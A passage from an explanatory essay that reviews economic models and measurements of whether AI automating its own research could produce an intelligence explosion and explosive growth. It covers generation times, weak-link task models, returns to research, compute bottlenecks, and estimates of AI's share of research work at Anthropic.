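Real generation times probably have a minimum. Ord notes that some feedback loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought points out that more efficient training could shorten training runs. This would help for a while, but training will almost certainly always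 take some time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, adds that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with an equation that includes a delay between making an improvement and using it. Any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however high r is.

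A minimum generation time prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth can still be explosive. The table uses Chan and colleagues' figures but assumes that each new AI system starts work only at the end of a three-month generation.

| Month | Software quality with instant feedback | Software quality with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
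| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 109 |
| 30 | – | 1,960 |

The delay removes the singularity, but software still improves almost 2,000-fold in two and a half years, only a year later than with instant feedback. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt calculations that reach infinity on a particular date, but a much weaker reason to expect ordinary growth.

### Four phases and a plateau

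If generation times fall only to some minimum, acceleration has to end even before AI approaches a limit on its abilities. Ord considers a path with four phases plausible:

0. Human researchers drive progress, and AI improves exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
2. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
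3. AI approaches a ceiling, and its progress flattens into a plateau.

Suppose each generation of AI is 10% better than the last. If every generation takes three months, AI improves by 46% a year. If the first takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a generation takes only a week after about 28 months. If generation times then stop falling, AI improves about 140-fold every year from then on. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, AI improves linearly once generation times stop falling.

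Progress could plateau at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. AI might stop improving long before it reasons perfectly, because it reaches the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, or available training data. A flaw in the first systems might also stall the process early. The mathematics does not require an intelligence explosion to end with a nearly perfect mind, though people who expect an explosion often imagine that it will.

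In this account, the Singularity would be a transition from one exponential rate to another, followed by a plateau. This resembles Hanson's series of growth modes, except that Ord describes AI capability and Hanson describes the whole economy. Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

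### What short-run measurements can tell us

Ord argues that unless we already know the form of the equation, we can't tell whether AI progress will reach infinity by measuring whether it is speeding up over a limited period, because the answer depends on the whole curve. Growth that is slow in one period can speed up later, and fast growth can run into a limit.

If AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Anyone who assumed that growth follows a power of A would instead conclude from those first three months that a singularity is coming. An estimate of p above 1 is therefore some evidence for an explosion, but only over the measured range. Ord would also look at how p is changing and how far generation times could still fall. He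 suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Even when the growth equation is known, it can take a long time to detect that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every new idea as it arrives and must decide whether ideas are arriving at a constant or rising rate. The observer knows the starting rate and how large any acceleration would be. If each idea doubles software quality and r is 1.39, their formula implies the observer needs about eight ideas to limit the chance of error to 5%. By then, almost 90% of the expected time to infinity has passed. If each idea improves software by only 1%, the observer needs about 130 ideas, but about 60% of the time remains. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

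### How the measure changes the curve

The shape of the curve also depends on how we measure AI, as with the chess ratings that Thorstad cites. The Elo system measures the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, it is equally correct to describe its progress as linear, based on its rating, or exponential, based on its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow by about a third each year.

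Whether growth is singular depends less on this choice. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between these scales can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a singularity.

Some changes of scale can turn an infinite value into a finite one. For example, reliability can be measured by the average time between mistakes or by the share of correct answers. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time becomes infinite, but the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in the first equations turned out to come only from the choice of coordinates.

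METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, is a measure of this kind. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, however long. Such a system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality. The horizon measures task length, not working speed, so a longer horizon need not shorten generation times.

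Software efficiency has a similar weakness, because it could in principle become infinite while AI remained poor at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. The equation L = C × A therefore models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and Ord points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards the labour model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

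### More researchers or better researchers

Treating research effort as computing power times efficiency also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

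Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that all have to be done. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, counting any improvement in quality as more work. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

Improving AI's efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient but still can't do some essential tasks, progress is limited by the fixed number of human researchers who must do them. Improving its capability alone cannot sustain one either. AI takes over more tasks, but the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow because the same computers have to do all of them.

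Each kind of progress has its own returns:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Growth keeps accelerating only if both r_E and r_C exceed 1, and the smaller of them determines how strongly it accelerates. AI never has to automate research completely for this to happen, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

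Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends. For efficiency, he divided the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. For capability, he combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. Under his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans.

| | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
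|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence. A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than the other inputs combined.

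How far the returns exceed 1 matters as much as whether they do. If r is 1.07 and β is about 1, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. Starting from doublings of 4.5 months, a tenfold acceleration would take about seven years and 47 doublings, which amounts to a 200-trillion-fold improvement in software. Software would very probably reach a limit long before then, so returns barely above 1 would produce something much like exponential growth followed by a plateau. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the same acceleration requires only a 370-fold improvement.

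The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. It also represents any AI advantage over the best humans in choosing research directions only as greater efficiency. Because it assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, it can't describe what would happen after full automation, the case that Chan and colleagues consider.

### The strength of the loop today

These calculations concern a world in which AI already does most or all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough now. They trace it as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates without more people or computing power if the product of three effects exceeds 1:

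return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, the last effect is about 6.5. The middle effect must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

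So far, each point seems to have raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, so the true effect is probably further below the threshold. They also think the effect is growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

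This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. He asks what will eventually happen if AI keeps taking over research tasks at the recent pace, whereas Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback while people still do many of those tasks. The feedback loop could be too weak today but become strong enough as more tasks are automated.

Crossing the threshold may bring only a temporary growth spurt. If AI researchers can improve only some of the algorithms that a system needs, the others become bottlenecks, and progress stalls until someone improves them too. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

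The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve more slowly at the wider range of work the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every ability. Mathematics and software could then advance very rapidly while progress remained slow in fields where results are harder to check.

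## From better AI to faster economic growth

An AI that excels at mathematics and software does not by itself produce more food, houses, transport or care. Whether an explosion in AI capability would become an explosion in technology and output depends on how far fast progress in some kinds of work can make up for slow progress in others. Economists study this with task models, which describe the economy as a list of tasks that people or machines can do.

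### Tasks that depend on one another

In a task model, each task i produces an amount Yᵢ, and total output is:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight αᵢ reflects how important the task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Butter and margarine have a high σ, while left and right shoes have a σ close to zero.

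Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks that each produce 1. AI then multiplies the output of the first task, while the second stays at 1. The table shows total output.

| σ | First task grows 10-fold | First task grows 1,000-fold | First task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | infinite |

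When σ is below 1, the second task is a weak link that limits total output however productive the first becomes, but there is no such limit when σ is 1 or more. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, illustrates a weak link with the space shuttle *Challenger*. It was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives two reasons to think σ is below 1. First, the share of US business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen as computers became cheaper. Second, most studies of how easily machines can replace workers find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies also count firms that switch whole tasks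 from workers to machines, so σ itself should be lower than their estimates, and Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

### What infinite software would be worth

If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. The gain is 2% if σ is 0.5, but less than 1% with his and Tonetti's own value of 0.3.

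They repeat the exercise for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They estimate that this work makes up a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of GDP, and the office workers all move into the remaining jobs. That would double the labour in those jobs and, with σ at 0.3, raise the gain from 19% to about 48%. But retraining would take years, and not every accountant can become a good nurse or electrician. The calculation also measures only a one-time gain before the rest of the economy responds, so it leaves out the inventions that unlimited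 cognitive work would produce, such as better robots.

Weak links make losses much larger than gains. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks cuts output by 68% (Neely 2026, *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*). Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits and hasten its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

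### What automation did before AI

To study more than one-time gains, Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. For example, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was.

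No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to exist in 1950 and be something people could do by hand. They also asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

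Combining these estimates with official data on output and wages, they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared, because the remaining human tasks would have held everything else back.

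These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. The estimates are still a more useful starting point than a guess, because the resulting model has to fit seventy years of actual growth.

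### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate automation leading to more automation. Some output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole US economy. One simulation assumes that AI continues the historical patterns of automation, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table uses the March 2026 version of their paper.

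| | AI continues the past | Whole economy behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| If machines eventually do everything | growth explodes after 2100 | income becomes infinite just before 2060 |

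In the first simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, although the paper's chart seems to show it reaching that rate about fifteen years earlier. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth, a gain few people would notice over four decades.

Growth after that depends on the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. These three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so, as Ord found for AI progress, short-run data cannot show which one the economy is on.

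### When machines do everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. Bottlenecks can hold growth back as long as some tasks remain unautomated, but growth can explode if AI takes over all production and research.

The reason is that people are the one important input that an economy cannot manufacture. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines do all the work, output is simply Y = BK, where K is the stock of machines and B is what each unit of machinery produces in a year. Output then grows at this rate:

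growth rate = share of output invested × B − rate at which machines wear out

Jones and Tonetti assume that society invests 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that a dollar of capital initially produces about 40 cents of output a year. With these figures, a fully automated economy would grow by 3% a year. It would grow by 11% a year if machines became twice as productive and by 27% if they became four times as productive. For explosive growth of 30% a year, machines would have to become slightly more than four times as productive.

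This also lowers the threshold from the previous section. With a fixed stock of computers, AI research explodes only if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. If output can also buy more machines, and machines do everything, any r above zero is enough. Output then grows exponentially even if technology stays constant, so research spending can too. Technology therefore keeps improving, however hard ideas become to find, and each improvement raises the growth rate. This holds only while the economy does not run short of something it can't manufacture, such as land.

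Davidson's 2021 report, the source of the 30% threshold, relies largely on this mechanism. AI could restart the old feedback between output and ideas, because more output would pay for more AI workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought nobody should be highly confident in it, partly because regulation or physical bottlenecks might prevent it.

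Explosive growth may not require complete automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models several fields of research that use one another's discoveries. For example, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

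A simple case with two fields shows how the feedback adds up. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of hardware research, and the amount of AI labour equals software efficiency times chip performance. If σ within hardware research is 1, growth explodes when:

r for software + 0.05 × r for hardware > 1

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chips. Hardware contributes 0.25, so r for software needs to exceed only 0.75 instead of 1. A small amount of automation in a field with high returns can make up for weak returns elsewhere.

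In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields produce a singularity within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, it takes about four decades. Much of the difference is probably because the first model extrapolates recent trends in AI, while the second uses data from seventy years of ordinary automation. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

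Even slow automation might eventually lead to explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. If machines eventually do everything, automating the last tasks always takes a long time, because the share left to people falls as a power of time. For example, people might still do 10% of tasks after 20 years, 5% after 40 and 2.5% after 80. In the model, growth still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate capital, although wages stagnate.

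### How soon the last tasks go

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links slow growth, but they expect the links to disappear much sooner. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they think people will probably still do for several decades, such as caring for a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts instead that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, and that the economy will grow by at least 30% a year by 2040.

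Bayesian Investor argues that AI has become general enough for skills learned in one task to carry over to others, a change too recent to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Robots now mostly need better hardware, which is ordinary engineering. The forecast uses Jones and Tonetti's model and changes only the date when machines can do general human labour, from the 2040s or later to around 2030.

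In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to the model itself. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", which do human jobs but which firms can produce as quickly as they can pay for them. He admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

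Coey's point about directed research is the most serious of these objections because the reward for automating weak links keeps rising. As everything else gets cheaper, these remaining human tasks take a growing share of spending. But a large reward does not guarantee a quick solution. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a famous race between driverless cars in 2005. He also recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

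Both examples show that impressive performance at one task is weak evidence about a whole occupation, though they don't show how long the last tasks will take with today's AI. Bayesian Investor's case for 2030 relies on extending METR's measurements of computer tasks to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, because rewiring millions of buildings would require building millions of robots first.

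Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities and still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, five things would all have to happen:

- Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
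- Firms would have to invest in the extra production, and somebody would have to buy it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage.
- AI would have to automate research and greatly speed up technology.

The condition about spending matters because economists weight each product by its share of spending when they calculate growth. If the output of automated goods grows by 50% a year and everything else by 2%, the economy grows by 26% as long as people spend half their money on automated goods. But that share can fall as the goods become cheaper, as it has for computers. If it falls to 10%, the economy grows by less than 7%.

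Moll and Imas also suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would make them twice as rich, and growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich, a gain that would take two centuries on the steady path. Their conditions make such rapid growth unlikely soon. They deliberately say nothing about 2080 or 2100, so their argument doesn't rule out a later explosion.

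Jones himself does not rule one out. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of his journal article, suggests that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. He finished the article before taking leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic.

### Low estimates and slow institutions

One of the lowest estimates comes from the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 of a percentage point a year. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026) explains that Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% in tasks worth 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.65%.

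This method works well for small changes, but it leaves out any effect of AI on research, and its answer depends almost entirely on how many tasks one expects AI to do. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Even that would raise US growth from 2% to less than 3%.

Acemoglu's estimate still looks reasonable for the first few years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effect on total productivity still appeared small, and that most firms used AI little or not at all. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw the first signs of a gain in data released by March 2026, but Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably has older causes. A small early effect does little to help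 choose between the longer-run forecasts, though. In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, incomes are only 3% above trend by 2040, even on the path where growth later explodes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI takes effect. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they say its effects will be delayed while companies reorganise, professions change their habits and governments write new rules. In terms of task models, institutions are weak links that better software does not improve.

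Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, which suggests that institutions could also delay an AI-driven growth explosion by decades. But if they delayed it by 50 years, growth would still not be steady for the remaining 150 years of a two-century period. To keep growth steady throughout, institutions would have to resist change for generations, in every country that could gain an advantage by adapting first.

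### How much a calibrated model can settle

Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers so that it reproduces known facts. Calibration can reveal that a forecast contradicts the past, but not whether the future will resemble the past. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations use the same equations and differ mainly in how quickly better ideas improve machines. That difference leads to growth of 2.5% in 2075 in one simulation and infinite income before 2060 in the other.

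They summarise the strength of the whole feedback loop, from ideas to automation to output and back to ideas, in a single number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, income per person eventually grows at this rate:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the other. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year. A Φ of 0.90 gives 9%, 0.67 gives 2%, and at 1 growth has no limit. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are not nearly accurate enough to tell these values apart. The formula also gives zero growth if population stops growing, and the United Nations expects population growth to stop this century.

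The published numbers have already changed. In the first simulation, the projected gain in income by 2060 was 19% in January 2026, 13% in March and 15% in Jones's slides from May. In the second, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% to 13% between March and May. By July, according to Bayesian Investor, σ was 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the 68% loss that Neely reports also implies a σ of 0.2. Jones and Tonetti kept the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* when they released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. Their general conclusion has changed less than any of the dates. The dates in the computer simulation are probably too early, since growth in that simulation starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate.

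None of these simulations produces the steady path. Growth either accelerates or, if some tasks are never automated, rises for decades and then falls towards 0.5%. For the formula to give 1.16% a year, Φ would have to be about 0.54, little more than half of Jones and Tonetti's lower estimate. Population would also have to keep growing by 1% a year, reaching about 60 billion after two centuries.

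## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research

If AI eventually does all AI research, software progress will accelerate only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Estimates of r for AI software are rough because companies publish little about how much research they do or how much more efficient it makes their systems.

### The returns to research on AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured output as software efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given performance, and research effort as the number of papers published in each field.

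Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues give a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, which is entirely above the threshold of 1. The other two ranges, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values above and below it.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past some layers of a neural network, but these came from work on images, which a count of language papers leaves out. Chan and colleagues point out that estimates of r could be too high because some of the apparent return to research may come from bigger computers. Computing power grew rapidly during the same years, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in very large training runs.

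Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, which is roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.95.

This figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a system. Only this rate varies in the table; the other values are Ho and Whitfill's.

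| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if computing power grows too | r if computing power is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last column describes a software explosion, in which AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips. If researchers make up a third of research effort, multiplying them alone brings a third of the return. The same correction lowers the central estimates based on paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6. Ho and Whitfill leave open the possibility of an explosion, because the correction depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

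### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI companies test most of their ideas by training models, so a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Or they might choose experiments so well that they need to run far fewer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers. They measured this with σ, the elasticity of substitution from the task models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the more strongly companies shifted towards it in response, the higher the estimate of σ.

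If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, and whether an explosion happens depends on r, as before. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model:

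- *Computing power as such.* What matters is the total amount available for research. This version gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can replace computing power easily.
- *Experiments near the frontier.* What matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

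The answers differ because computing power got cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates would still hold if that ratio was wrong by the same factor every year. But if it changed over time, the second version in particular could be badly wrong, because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

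There is also a dispute about how much compute experiments need as software improves. If researchers keep testing AI models of the same ability, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, and the bottleneck disappears. The bottleneck remains in the second version of the model, because companies use the same gains to train more capable AI models, and experiments on those take as much compute as before.

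Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets, and checking whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A combined experiment could show which of the two versions is right. Teams would receive random amounts of both labour and computing power and try to improve models of several sizes. The results would support the first version if extra labour made up for scarce computing power at every size, and the second if it helped less as the models grew. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such an experiment cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still.

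### How much of the work AI does

According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude led, meaning work Claude completed by itself with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. They could apply one standard to far more work than people could read, but they may share blind spots with the systems they rated.

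The share of work that AI does differs from the speed-up it produces. If Claude's 26% takes no human time, people spend the time they save on the other 74%, and the mix of tasks stays the same, the company gets 1/0.74 times as much done, a gain of 35%. Similarly, if engineers spend a third of their time writing code and AI saves them 90% of that, they work about 1.4 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since AI may be doing tasks that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

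Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that, for this second reason, engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive. By Anthropic's own figures, its code per engineer was about eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 (the count that Cunningham and colleagues cite) and over 45 times that level in the third quarter (the count in the filing). Even if the two counts were made somewhat differently, it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months.

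### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids these problems by timing people on real work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

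METR began a larger trial later that year, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI had become so useful that METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without it.

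These trials timed individual developers using the public tools of 2025, so they are weak evidence about research teams using unreleased models in late 2026. Their most lasting result is that people judge their own speed badly. In a later METR survey, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported when the company tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was also their own estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess risk and found it to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

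### Has research as a whole sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

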